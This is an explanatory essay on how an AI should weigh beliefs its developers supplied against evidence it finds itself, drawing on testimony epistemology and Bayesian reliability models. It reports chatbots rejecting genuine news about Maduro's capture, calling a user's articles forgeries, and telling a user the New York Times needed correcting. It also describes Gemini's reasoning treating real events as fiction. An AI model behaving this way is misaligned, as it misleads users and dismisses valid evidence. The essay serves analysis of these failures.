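# How an AI should weigh beliefs it acquired itself against beliefs its developers gave it

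## What does it mean for an AI to be given a belief, or to acquire one itself?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Some of what such a system treats as true comes from its developers, who choose the training material, reward some answers over others and write instructions that precede every conversation. The system picks up more while people use it, by searching the web, running tools, reading what users type and drawing conclusions. Beliefs from these two sources can conflict, as when a developer has trained a model to hold that a certain drug is safe and the model then finds a clinical trial that points the other way.

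The question is much older than computing. Philosophers have long asked when a person should believe someone else's *testimony*, by which they mean any assertion offered as true. Statisticians have worked out how much a report from an unreliable source should change an opinion, and logicians have written rules for revising a set of beliefs when a new one contradicts it. The question is practical for AI because the world keeps changing after a model's training ends.

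### The Maduro denials

On 3 January 2026 US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York. Hours later the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, said credible reporting did not support the premise and any sensational claims probably came from misinformation. In *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, the AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that Claude and Google's chatbot had avoided the mistake.

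Wired attributed the errors to the *knowledge cutoff*, the date after which a model's training text contains nothing. For that version of ChatGPT, the cutoff was September 2024. In Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the Tow Center, a research group at Columbia University, argued that the cutoff could not fully explain the errors. When its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly, and OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the problem was the software that determines when to search. Marcus, who got no such error a couple of hours after Wired did, guessed that people at OpenAI had already patched that particular answer. Either explanation fits a wrong answer followed by a right one, and outsiders can't easily choose between them because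 the companies don't disclose how they determine which questions trigger a search.

So a search may be enough. Giving the chatbot the evidence directly worked much less well. The same week, the philosopher Brian Earp (2026), in *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?*, described asking ChatGPT 5.2 why the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won that prize. ChatGPT replied that she had won the European Parliament's Sakharov Prize, not the Nobel, and that people confuse the two. When Earp pasted in a sentence from that week's New York Times that mentioned her Nobel, ChatGPT answered that the newspaper was wrong and should print a correction. Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) gives August 2025 as the end of that model's training data, and the Nobel committee announced Machado's prize that October. Machado had in fact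 won the Sakharov Prize in 2024, so ChatGPT reached a false conclusion from true information.

In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a transcript that a blogger published in April 2026, is the longest record of such an argument. It is one person's account of one conversation, but it shows each step. The blogger mentioned Maduro's arrest, and ChatGPT replied that Maduro remained in power and invited sources. The blogger listed several, including CNN, Al Jazeera, NPR and the Library of Congress. ChatGPT said the list might be an artefact of AI-written search results and asked for the text of an actual article. The blogger pasted a BBC report. ChatGPT judged it a fabrication, partly because the byline lacked spaces between words and the word "ADVERTISEMENT" appeared mid-text, though copying a web page often produces both.

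Next came an Associated Press story from that same month. ChatGPT granted that this was a stronger attempt, and then held the quality against it: the more authentic the text looked, the more revealing its flaws. It asked for something hard to fake, such as a working link or an official release. The blogger posted an extract from President Trump's State of the Union address describing the raid, and then the whole speech. By now the documents all agreed with one another, and ChatGPT took the agreement as a sign of forgery too. In its replies to these documents it cited no search of its own. (A link might not have helped. Coleman (2026), in *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, complained on a Microsoft support page that Copilot, the company's chatbot, had dismissed links as well as screenshots.)

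None of the documents changed ChatGPT's position, but a question with no evidence attached did have a small effect. In the same conversation, ChatGPT had also denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York. On 22 May the blogger came back and asked whether it had changed its mind about that. ChatGPT withdrew its certainty, explaining that it had fallen back on "an older baseline", but did not accept that Mamdani was mayor.

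In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got a day's early access to Google's Gemini 3, whose training data stopped in 2024. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*, Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results to prove the year. Gemini accused him of uploading AI-generated fakes and listed details that it said gave them away. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. When he did, Gemini looked up the same headlines, confirmed them and apologised. It accepted through its search tool nearly the same content it had rejected from a user.

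That preference has some merit, because a user can forge a screenshot more easily than the web pages a search returns. But search results are also testimony, since someone had to write them.

### How beliefs get in

A model's *parametric knowledge* is what it can state from its trained weights alone (the weights are the numbers that training adjusts). Its *context* is the text it receives or gathers while it works. A *knowledge conflict* is a disagreement between the two, or within either. The first two terms separate beliefs by where they are stored, but asking who chose a belief's content is a better way to decide which source to trust.

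In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text from the web, books and other sources. ChatGPT picked up the belief that Maduro governs Venezuela at this stage, along with grammar and the boiling point of water, because the claim appeared in thousands of documents. Nobody at OpenAI decided that it should believe this. Beliefs acquired this way are *absorbed*, and they include most of what a model can state about the world.

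A *supplied* belief is one whose content the developers chose. They can add texts to the training data that they hand-picked for what the texts assert. They can train the model further towards chosen answers by having people or other models grade its replies and making the high-graded kind more likely. Or they can train it on a large number of machine-written articles, memos and forum posts that all take some claim for granted (synthetic document finetuning, or SDF). The *system prompt*, text that the company which built or deployed the AI places before a conversation, can supply a belief without changing the weights. It can give today's date, or the name of a product that came out last week. A line giving the year would have supplied Gemini with a belief that conflicted with the one it had absorbed.

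*Self-acquired* beliefs form while a system is in use, when it retrieves a page, runs a program and reads the output, or takes a user's word for something. Some systems also keep notes from one conversation and read them in the next, and a model can infer something it never read. These beliefs are newer than those stored in the model's weights, but they can be false. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026) records that a BBC journalist published a blog post full of invented facts, which ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated as true. Systems can also pick up corrections this way. After the British fact-checking charity Full Fact published its findings on a fake Ryanair picture, every chatbot that had been wrong about the picture began to answer correctly. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, also dropped a false quotation attributed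 to Mamdani after a fact check, but its corrected answer denied that he was mayor of New York.

Plenty of real beliefs have mixed parentage. Take a search tool whose sources the developer selected. Matthew DeVerna led a study of political... 

fact-checking by language models, which Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises. Working from built-in knowledge alone, the models scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3 on macro F1, a measure that averages performance over all the possible verdicts and reaches 1 for a perfect checker. Reasoning and web search did not rescue them. High-quality evidence that people had curated helped a good deal. An AI that reads such a collection and reaches a verdict has acquired the verdict itself, but whoever built the collection decided what it could find.

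The decision to search is mixed in the same way. A Perplexity spokesman told Wired that the system had flagged the Maduro question as "likely fraud" and so may have spent less computation on it, which could leave it relying on stale data. Perplexity chose the filter that made a bad answer likely, but not the answer itself. If Marcus guessed right about OpenAI, then ChatGPT's corrected answer was a supplied belief that looked from outside like a discovery. A model that writes down a claim from its system prompt and reads the note a week later may also mistake its developer's claim for its own finding.

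ChatGPT's denials are also mixed cases. No text from before the training cutoff could have denied a raid that took place in January 2026. The training data contained "Maduro is president" and a great deal about how newspapers behave, and from these absorbed premises ChatGPT reached its own conclusion during the conversation that he had not been captured. Some of its resistance to the fresh evidence therefore came from its own reasoning, not just from its training.

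### Whether "belief" is the right word

All this assumes that a language model has beliefs, which some people doubt. Three kinds of evidence bear on this. The first is whether the model gives the same answer when a user rephrases the question, asks in another language or pushes back. The second is whether it uses the belief in its reasoning. A model that believes Maduro is in a New York jail, for example, should take that into account when someone asks who signs Venezuela's oil contracts. The third comes from the numbers a model computes while it processes a sentence. Researchers can test whether some pattern in them separates the statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false.

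A model's output can suggest a belief that its reasoning contradicts. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes editing a non-fiction newsletter about recent events with Gemini 3 Pro. The model made the edits without objecting, but the summary of its reasoning that Google displays showed it treating the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" set in 2025. Anyone who saw only the edits would have thought the model believed the events were real.

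An AI's beliefs can also be unstable. In a post reprinted by In That Howling Infinite, the blogger Abe Gurko describes arguing with ChatGPT until it conceded that Mamdani was mayor. When he then showed it a draft about the argument, it warned him not to publish because, it said, the mayor was Eric Adams. This fits Marcus's view that pure language models correlate words and "lack stable, revisable world models", so they have no underlying model for evidence to revise.

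That objection is strong against any claim that a model believes things just as a person does, but weaker if "believes" means only that the model answers, reasons and represents the world, to some extent, as if a claim were true. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, can be patchy and requires no inner experience. Gemini's "Oh my god" on discovering the year is no evidence of shock, but its answers about the date changed, and so did the inferences it drew from them.

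### Credence, Bayes' rule and defeaters

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Bayes' rule gives the credence that someone should have in a hypothesis *H* after learning some evidence *E*:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | ¬H) × P(¬H)]

Here P(H) is the credence in *H* before seeing the evidence, ¬H means that *H* is false, and P(E | H) is the probability of seeing the evidence if *H* is true. The evidence supports *H* to the extent that it is more likely if *H* is true than if *H* is false.

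Let *H* be the capture of Maduro, with a starting credence of 0.001, since armies seldom seize foreign presidents. Let *E* be a pasted BBC report. Suppose a user would produce such a report with probability 0.8 if the capture had happened and 0.004 if it hadn't, since few people bother with hoaxes. These numbers are invented. The top of the fraction is 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0008, the bottom is 0.0008 + 0.004 × 0.999 = 0.004796, and the new credence is about 0.17. The capture is still improbable after one report, so ChatGPT's first doubts were reasonable enough. If the user adds an Associated Press story with the same two probabilities, independent of the first report, the rule raises the credence from 0.17 to about 0.98.

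This result depends on the two texts being independent. If a single hoaxer would have forged both, the second adds almost nothing and the credence stays near 0.17. ChatGPT's objection that all the documents reached it through one person was therefore the reasonable part of its case, but a search would have tested whether the texts were independent.

The rest of ChatGPT's case is weak. It argued repeatedly that such a large event would have left records everywhere, and that ChatGPT had no record of it. This is a strong argument if the event would have happened before the training cutoff. After the cutoff, the weights will hold no record whether or not the event happened, so P(E | H) and P(E | ¬H) both equal 1, and Bayes' rule leaves the credence unchanged.

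If some possible documents would count as evidence against the capture, others must count in its favor. Under the rules of probability, a credence must equal the average of the credences one might have after looking, weighted by how likely each outcome is. If a polished article would lower the credence, a clumsy one has to raise it. ChatGPT trusted the BBC text less because it was clumsy and the AP text less because it was polished. No single assignment of probabilities allows both, unless some other feature of the articles made the difference.

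Philosophers also have a way to describe how new information affects a belief without using numbers. They call a reason to give up a belief a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, as the AP story is for "Maduro is in power in Caracas". An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the belief, which may still be true. For example, if a thermometer reads 30 degrees, learning that it has been lying in the sun undercuts the belief that the air is 30 degrees. A defeater can itself be defeated. The missing spaces in the BBC byline undercut the article as evidence, but knowing that copying and pasting can remove spaces undercuts that reason for doubt.

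A knowledge cutoff gives an AI reason to doubt any belief from its training about who holds an office now, even before a user pastes in any evidence, but no reason to think that a particular officeholder has left. ChatGPT reached roughly this position on 22 May, when it accepted that its information about New York might be out of date but did not name Mamdani as mayor. To do that, it would have needed to trust the blogger's documents or check for itself.

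## Does an AI need a reason before it trusts what its developers told it?

Almost all people learn about the battle of Waterloo and the distance to the Moon from books and teachers, and philosophers mostly agree that this gives them knowledge. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Testimony* (2018) quotes even David Hume, the eighteenth-century sceptic, calling reasoning from other people's reports "necessary to human life". Philosophers disagree about whether a listener needs some evidence about a speaker before believing them. An AI's developers are speakers of a sort, and when a model starts work it has checked almost none of the beliefs they gave it.

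### Reasons first or trust first

*Reductionists* think testimony deserves belief only so far as other evidence shows it to be reliable. They trace this view to Hume, and they include the contemporary philosopher Elizabeth Fricker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes their principle this way. A listener may justifiably believe a speaker if and only if the listener (a) has positive reasons to think the testimony reliable that don't ultimately rest on testimony, and (b) has no undefeated defeater for it (an unanswered reason to doubt it).

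*Non-reductionists* hold that listeners need no positive reason to believe what a speaker asserts. Listeners have a presumptive right to believe it until a reason for doubt turns up that is not itself defeated. The view goes back to Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, and its more recent defenders include C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. *How to Be an Anti-Reductionist* (Simion and Kelp, 2020) quotes Burge's version, which lets a listener believe anything intelligible that someone presents as true, unless the listener has stronger reasons against it.

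The two principles give different answers when a listener has no evidence for or against trusting the speaker. Suppose a shop writes in a chatbot's system prompt that it closes at six, and the chatbot has never come across this shop. A non-reductionist would let it tell customers "six". A reductionist would first want a reason to trust the shop, though perhaps it would be enough that shops generally know their own hours and gain nothing by misstating them.

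But the chatbot learned that about shops from text that people wrote, so this reason also rests on testimony, and (a) rules it out. Coady made this objection in a general form. To confirm what Alice says, someone may have to ask Bill, then ask Carly to confirm what Bill says, and the chain either never ends or comes back to Alice. People can sometimes check for themselves, but not often enough to establish that testimony in general is reliable, and a language model that has only ever read text can hardly check at all. Strict reductionism would leave such a model with very few justified beliefs beyond logic and arithmetic.

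Under Fricker's *local* reductionism, the listener needs only reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, not evidence about testimony as a whole. This is sensible in one way, because most people are more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. But it still seems to require too much of a traveller who asks a stranger in a foreign city for directions to a hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger, yet most of us would think it reasonable to follow the directions.

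The main objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Jennifer Lackey, an American philosopher, imagines someone who sees aliens drop a notebook. It is written in what looks like English and records that hungry tigers ate some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the notebook, but also no reason to believe it, and believing it would be silly. ChatGPT and Gemini did roughly what a bare presumption of trust allows when they repeated the invented facts in a BBC journalist's blog post.

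Burge argues for trusting first. An intelligible statement comes from a being that can reason, and reason aims at truth, so the statement is some indication of the truth. Simion and Kelp reply that people also reason about how to get what they want, and lying is sometimes the rational way to get it. This is a good reply in the case of developers, because a company that sells a medical chatbot stands to gain if the chatbot believes the company's other products are safe.

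Peter Graham, another non-reductionist, answers that people tend to be honest even when honesty is against their interests. He compares testimony to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 euros and neither player gets anything if the other refuses. A purely selfish proposer would offer one euro, but across many cultures proposers offer nearer 40. A popular explanation is that they have internalised a norm of fairness, and Graham thinks people internalise a norm of telling the truth in the same way. It is less clear whether a company does. Graham also expects listeners to watch for signs of dishonesty, but as Simion and Kelp point out, psychologists have repeatedly found that people detect lies only slightly better than chance. Watching for such signs would protect an AI only if it were much better at detecting lies than people are.

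Hybrid views keep the presumption of trust for those who can't do without it. Fricker grants it to young children and asks adults for positive reasons. For Lackey, the listener needs only enough reason to make believing not irrational, but the speaker must also be reliable. Fricker's division suits an AI rather well. During pretraining, a model has no independent position from which to ask for reasons. Once it can search, measure and compare sources, it has one, and it should no longer accept important, easily checked claims without a reason, as it accepted everything at the start.

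### How far an AI resembles a child

Children are a particular problem for reductionism. A three-year-old learns from its parents before it has lived long enough to establish that they are reliable.

Children are choosier than this objection assumes. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) summarises experiments in which preschoolers noticed which speakers named familiar objects correctly and preferred those speakers' names for new objects. Four-year-olds kept track of which speakers were right more often. Children also favoured speakers who got the answers alone over speakers who had help. These findings support the reductionist only a little, because a child can notice that someone has called a ball a shoe only if somebody has already taught it the word "ball". The child had to trust that earlier speaker before it could use what it learned to decide whom to go on trusting.

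Language models can adjust their trust in a source to its track record if someone shows them the record. Guan gave six models a log of river forecasts by two informants in an invented village. One informant was right in 18 weeks out of 20, and the other in 10. Every model gave more credence to a new forecast from the more accurate informant, by 15.5 to 41.1 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

A model isn't usually given a log of its developers' errors, and it would find one hard to use. To recheck its other beliefs from the same source, it would need to remember which beliefs came from whom. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Reynolds (2026) argues that training on text preserves the general patterns of a subject more consistently than it preserves who made a claim, where they made it and what counted against it. A model might therefore learn that its developers were wrong on ten points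 and still be unable to identify its other beliefs that came from them. The system prompt is an exception, because the model can still see it and knows roughly who writes system prompts.

### Checking the developers with the developers' tools

To check its developers' claims, an AI has to use what they gave it. They chose its search tool and trained it to prefer some sources to others. The same training produced the reasoning it uses to compare those sources.

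People are in a similar position with their own minds. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (2017), the philosopher Linda Zagzebski observes that nobody can test whether their senses and memory work without using them. Her answer is to begin by trusting them and then watch for conflict. Someone who remembers turning off the lawn sprinklers and then hears them come on will drop the memory, without first proving that their hearing is good. An AI can do this too. If its developers tell it that a file has 40 rows and a program it runs counts 38, the AI can tell that something is wrong, even though the developers supplied the program.

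A check can be useful even if it comes from the developers being checked, but not if it would favour them whether or not they were right. Reynolds has a similar worry that automated checkers may repeat the mistakes of the system they check, and suggests testing both on the same questions to see how much their errors overlap. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10 questions in 100 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one question in 100, and the checker will catch about nine of the model's ten errors. If both learned the same falsehoods, they could be wrong on the same ten questions, and the checker would catch none of the errors.

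A developer could keep an AI from independently checking what it was told, without telling any further lies, by limiting its search tool to approved pages or training it to treat the developer's critics as cranks. Lackey describes a human version in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). The more insular a community is, the more easily its members' beliefs survive their own careful reflection, because the community also supplied the beliefs they reflect with. Zagzebski grants that people often can't see a prejudice that everyone around them shares, and thinks communities must take seriously how they look from outside. For an AI, outside sources include newspapers, measuring instruments and other companies' models. Each is a better check the less the AI's developers had to do with it, though other companies' models learned from much of the same web and may share the AI's errors.

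An AI's trust in its own reasoning doesn't give it a reason to trust the developers who gave it that reasoning, for example about kidney drugs. Zagzebski argues that people who trust their own faculties must, to be consistent, give some trust to others whose faculties are similar. Baril, reviewing Zagzebski's book *Epistemic Authority* under the same title, objects that this depends on why people trust themselves. Someone who trusts their own mind because they will get a cupcake for doing so has no reason to trust Joe's mind, however similar it is. Baril adds that the same is true of someone who trusts themselves out of necessity. An AI relies on its own reasoning out of necessity, because it has nothing else to reason with.

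### Whether training is a kind of telling

Training doesn't look much like telling, although the argument so far has treated a trained-in belief as something the developers told the AI. Some philosophers think that telling someone something means giving them an assurance, which works only if the listener recognises that the speaker means to give them a reason to believe it. A system prompt can meet that condition, but synthetic document finetuning doesn't, because the developers don't address the articles and forum posts to the model and the model doesn't take them as anyone's assurance.

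Some cases fall in between. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has written a long document, which it calls a constitution, about the character and values it wants Claude to have. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company wrote this document mainly for Claude, partly to inform it about its situation. That sounds like telling, but the company also intends the document to shape Claude, which goes well beyond what a speaker usually does to a listener.

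It may not matter much whether the developers were addressing the model. Someone who overhears a friend say that the ice cream shop is open seems to have as good a reason to believe it as the person the friend was talking to. But this assumes that the friend means it. A developer who plants a false claim as an experiment doesn't mean it, and the machine-written articles have no human author. Reynolds's description of what a text-trained model inherits, "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing", fits both cases.

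Once training is over, a supplied belief works more like a memory. People keep facts long after forgetting where they learned them, and Burge thinks they have a right to, which he calls an *entitlement*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Entitlement* explains that an entitlement lets a person rely on perception, memory or the word of others without being able to explain what makes these reliable, as long as nothing gives them cause for doubt. Part of the idea's appeal is that it covers children, who can't give such explanations. But storing a belief doesn't normally make it better supported. Someone who accepted a rumour in 2010 and has since forgotten the source has no better evidence for it now. Likewise, a model's weights can preserve whatever support a belief had when it was added, and a supplied belief was added because the developers chose it.

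Perhaps a trained-in belief is more like an instinct, which an animal has without being told and can't help having. The philosopher Fred Dretske wrote, "We have a right to accept what we are powerless to reject." He was thinking mainly of perception, such as when someone looking at a bright screen can't help believing it is there. Applied to AI without qualification, this principle would make a developer's claim more legitimate the more thoroughly it was trained in, which can't be right. Dretske restricts the principle to beliefs that a responsible thinker couldn't have avoided in the circumstances. Even so, his critics say that he confuses being blameless with being entitled. A brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer, can't be blamed for believing them, but its beliefs have no connection to the truth. An AI with a firmly trained-in false belief is in much the same position.

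Instincts are often connected to the facts. Animals tend to fear heights because falls killed many animals that didn't. A belief supplied by developers has a similar connection only if they had evidence for it, so both comparisons depend on how reliable the developers are. Until an AI learns that someone chose a belief for it, it can reasonably hold that belief by default, as people hold their memories. Once it learns this, it has to decide how far to trust the developers, as it would with any speaker.

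### When an authority's word replaces one's own reasons

If a developer knows far more than the AI about some subject, should the AI weigh the developer's word against its own evidence, or put that evidence aside?

Zagzebski recommends that a person put their own reasons aside if the speaker is a genuine authority. On her *preemption* thesis, an authority's belief gives a person a reason that "replaces my other reasons" on the question rather than adding to them. The reason is also independent of content, so if the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had the same reason to believe the opposite. Such deference is justified when the person carefully judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing the authority than by working the matter out alone. Even a thermometer can be an authority in this sense. Zagzebski adds that the person still has the preempted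 reasons, which may bear on other questions.

The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose someone knows that an authority makes fewer mistakes than they do, but gives its word only some extra weight. They will still follow their own view in some cases, and in those cases they will keep making mistakes at their own higher rate. Zagzebski supports this with experiments in which a green light flashes 75 percent of the time and a red one otherwise. Rats always choose green and are right 75 percent of the time. People guess green about 75 percent of the time, so they are right in only about 62.5 percent of cases (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

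Lackey thinks preemption leads to absurd results. If someone's pastor is their authority on moral matters and tells them that women are morally inferior to men, preemption lets the pastor's claim replace everything they know to the contrary. Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can show that the speaker was never an authority. Lackey answers that the listener has to weigh the claim against what they already know to recognise it as outrageous. It is also unclear what a listener should do when two authorities disagree. Lackey sees an expert as an adviser, like an expert witness whose testimony a jury considers along with the other evidence.

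Lackey also thinks that Raz's argument supports the wrong policy. A person would do better still by following an authority except when they are certain that it is wrong. This is true only if their certainty is a good guide. ChatGPT was close to certain that Maduro was in power in Caracas, and an exception for such cases would have let it dismiss every authority that reported his capture. (Lackey's earlier *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejected any general policy of always adding an authority's reasons, as well as one of always replacing one's own.)

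The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Katherine Dormandy with Lackey among the opponents of preemption. Dormandy is most concerned about reasons that agree with the authority. A hiker who has read about gentians and then hears a botanist identify one should keep both reasons. If the botanist turns out to be a fraud, the reading still supports the belief, whereas a hiker who relied on the botanist alone would have no reason left. Dormandy thinks reasons against a true authority do lose their force, because the authority has presumably considered them and still reached the opposite conclusion.

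In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower form of preemption. An expert's judgment already takes account of the evidence a layperson is likely to have, so a layperson who adds that evidence again risks counting it twice. Preemption therefore covers only evidence within the expert's domain that the expert has already considered. If a developer tells an AI that a drug is safe, the AI can still weigh a clinical trial that came out after the developer looked into the matter. This limit is important for AI because a model continues to receive new information long after its developers have finished training it.

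The views can lead to different verdicts in arithmetic. Suppose developers have tested a model and write in its system prompt that it gets a quarter of six-digit multiplications wrong, even when it works them out twice and the answers match. The model multiplies two six-digit numbers twice and gets matching answers. If it preempts, it relies on the developers' figure alone, and its credence in the result is 0.75. If it adds its own evidence to that figure, and assumes that matching answers are three times as likely when the result is right, Bayes' rule raises its credence to 0.9, and it may not use a calculator. Preemption gives the better answer here because the developers' figure already allows for matching answers. Lackey could accept this, since someone who weighs evidence carefully will notice when two pieces of it overlap.

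Suppose the system prompt states that the model gets *every* multiplication wrong, even two times three. Lackey would let the model reject this as plainly false. Grundmann would not, if the model had only its own arithmetic to go on. He compares such cases to a factory visitor who sees red objects and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. The model can't confirm its arithmetic by doing more arithmetic, just as the visitor can't confirm that the objects are red by looking again. The result is odd, but Grundmann seems right, because a model whose arithmetic had failed might be just as sure of its answers. In practice the model would have other evidence, which Grundmann would let it use. It could try a calculator, or consider how easily a person makes a mistake when typing a prompt.

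Every form of preemption requires the AI to first identify authorities correctly. Lackey's later article, *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert*, argues that predatory experts pose a problem even for the modified versions. A developer with something to sell would have a reason to become a predatory expert if it knew that its model would defer to it.

### What developers are experts on

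Grundmann defines one person as an expert relative to another in a domain if the first judges more reliably in it, using that domain's methods and evidence. Expertise therefore depends on the methods as well as the topic. An astronomer can predict a comet's return much better than other people can, but is no better at seeing that it has arrived.

Developers clearly know more than the AI about how they built it. They know when its training data end, which tools they have connected and how it performed in their tests, and the AI can discover little of this by examining itself. When Gemini refused to believe that it was 2025, Karpathy was the one who noticed that its search tool was off. Developers know much less about why a model gave a particular answer. The philosopher Alvin Goldman separates a field's *primary* questions, which researchers want to answer, from *secondary* questions about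 what evidence exists and what researchers make of it. Developers may be experts on what happens inside a trained network mainly in the secondary sense. They know which experiments people have run and how their colleagues interpret the results, but they still can't say why the model recommended one restaurant over another.

Developers are also experts on why they made a rule, since this depends on their own intentions. A company might instruct a chatbot never to state the maximum dose of a painkiller because it believes that many people who ask are in danger. The AI should normally accept that this is the company's reason, unless it suspects the company of hiding another. But the company could easily be wrong about whether many of those people are in danger, since that is a question about the world.

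Anthropic writes in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that it tries to explain itself because it wants Claude to understand, and ideally agree with, its reasoning. In most cases, it wants Claude to understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself. This is closer to Lackey's adviser than to Zagzebski's authority, because an explained rule gives the AI reasons to evaluate, and a pure authority would not have to provide any.

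AI developers have no special authority on medicine, elections or who won the Nobel Peace Prize. They may employ doctors, but then the expertise belongs to the doctors. In Lackey's example, an oncologist named Matilda tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so, without any details of the tests. Matilda may well know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the patient's questions, and Lackey thinks an expert who makes a flat assertion should be able to. A developer that trains a medical claim into a model passes it on much as Matilda does, and the model usually can't ask how anyone reached it.

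Success on one subject is weak evidence of reliability on another, and models restrict trust by subject to some extent. In Guan's village experiment, five of the six models trusted the better forecaster more about hidden natural causes, such as whether goat pens had caused a fever, but hardly more about whether spirits had. But models can also misjudge which subjects a speaker is reliable on. In another of Guan's experiments, models rated the credibility of deliberately meaningless New Age statements. People found the statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. Most of the models favored the spiritual leader, but they generally favored the physicist when Guan rewrote the statements in equally meaningless physics vocabulary. They seem to have been judging whether the words suited the speaker. If so, models might give a developer's false claim about software too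 much credit because it sounds like something a developer would say.

When a developer and an outside expert disagree, the AI faces the problem Goldman posed in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) of how a novice can choose between experts. The choice is easiest when something outside the dispute can settle it, as tomorrow's weather settles a disagreement between forecasters. Lackey suggests looking at who explains the matter more clearly and handles questions better, since a novice can judge that without knowing who is right. This seems a weak test for an AI, because clear explanations of false claims are now very easy to produce. Grundmann points to the opinions of other experts in the field. That is more useful, provided they reached their opinions separately, and it directs the novice to Goldman's secondary questions, which are often easier to answer than the primary ones.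 For example, an AI may be unable to tell whether a drug harms the kidneys but still be able to find out what the published trials reported and what most kidney specialists make of them. If those specialists think the drug is dangerous and a software company thinks it is safe, the AI can decide which to believe without knowing much pharmacology.

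## How much should a developer's claim count against contrary evidence?

Suppose a software company has told its AI that a drug is safe for the kidneys. The AI searches the medical literature, finds mostly evidence against the claim, and on that evidence alone would give it a credence of 0.05. The AI also thinks the company is usually right. The company's word should raise the AI's credence in the claim, but the AI should also trust the company less for making it. How much each changes depends on how likely an unreliable company would have been to make the same claim.

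### A developer that might be guessing

The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, worked out the arithmetic for scientific instruments that may be faulty, and it works equally well for people and companies. In their model, a reliable source asserts a claim if and only if the claim is true. An unreliable source's reports have nothing to do with the truth. The listener doesn't know which kind of source it is dealing with, so the calculation needs three numbers:

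- *h*, the AI's credence in the claim before it takes the developer's word into account
- *r*, its credence that the developer is reliable
- *a*, the probability that an unreliable developer would assert the claim anyway

A developer can come to assert the claim in three ways. The claim may be true and the developer reliable, which has probability hr. The claim may be true and the developer unreliable but lucky, with probability h(1 − r)a. Or the claim may be false and the developer unreliable, with probability (1 − h)(1 − r)a. These add up to hr + (1 − r)a. Bayes' rule then gives the AI's new credence in the claim:

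P(claim is true | developer asserts it) = h(r + (1 − r)a) / (hr + (1 − r)a)

It also gives the AI's new trust in the developer:

P(developer is reliable | developer asserts the claim) = hr / (hr + (1 − r)a)

If h is 0.05, r is 0.9 and a is 0.5, then 100 of every 2,000 claims like this one are true. Reliable developers consider 90 of the true claims and assert them all, while unreliable developers consider the other 10 and assert 5. Reliable developers assert none of the 1,900 false claims, but unreliable developers consider 190 of them and assert 95. In total, developers assert 190 claims, of which 95 are true and 90 come from reliable developers. The AI's credence in the claim therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.5, and its trust in the developer falls from 0.9 to about 0.47.

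People also sometimes believe a claim more after hearing it from someone, yet trust that person less for having made it. In *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018) asked 100 people to imagine an economist who was completely certain that the British stock market would crash within six months. The participants had thought a crash unlikely. After the prediction, they thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable.

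Trust in the developer falls whenever h is below a. A reliable developer would assert the claim only if it were true, which the AI believes with probability h. An unreliable developer would assert it with probability a. When a is larger, an unreliable developer is more likely to make the claim, so the claim is evidence that the developer is unreliable. If h and a are equal, trust doesn't change.

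The value of a depends on what the developer stands to gain. If the company sells the drug, it would probably call the drug safe whether or not it had investigated, so a might be 0.95. Without good evidence, it would hardly ever admit that its drug harms the kidneys, so for that claim a might be 0.02. In each row below, r is 0.9 and the AI starts with a credence of 0.05 in the developer's claim.

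| What the developer asserts | a | New credence in the claim | New trust in the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drug it has no stake in is safe | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| A drug it sells is safe | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| A drug it sells is harmful | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Precise claims can also have a low a. If an unreliable developer would pick a dose at random from a hundred possibilities, then a is 0.01. An AI that gave the stated dose a credence of 0.05 should raise it to 0.98, and should also trust the developer more. This assumes an unreliable developer guesses. A developer that wants the AI to believe a particular dose is correct will name that dose every time, so a will be close to 1 however precise the figure is.

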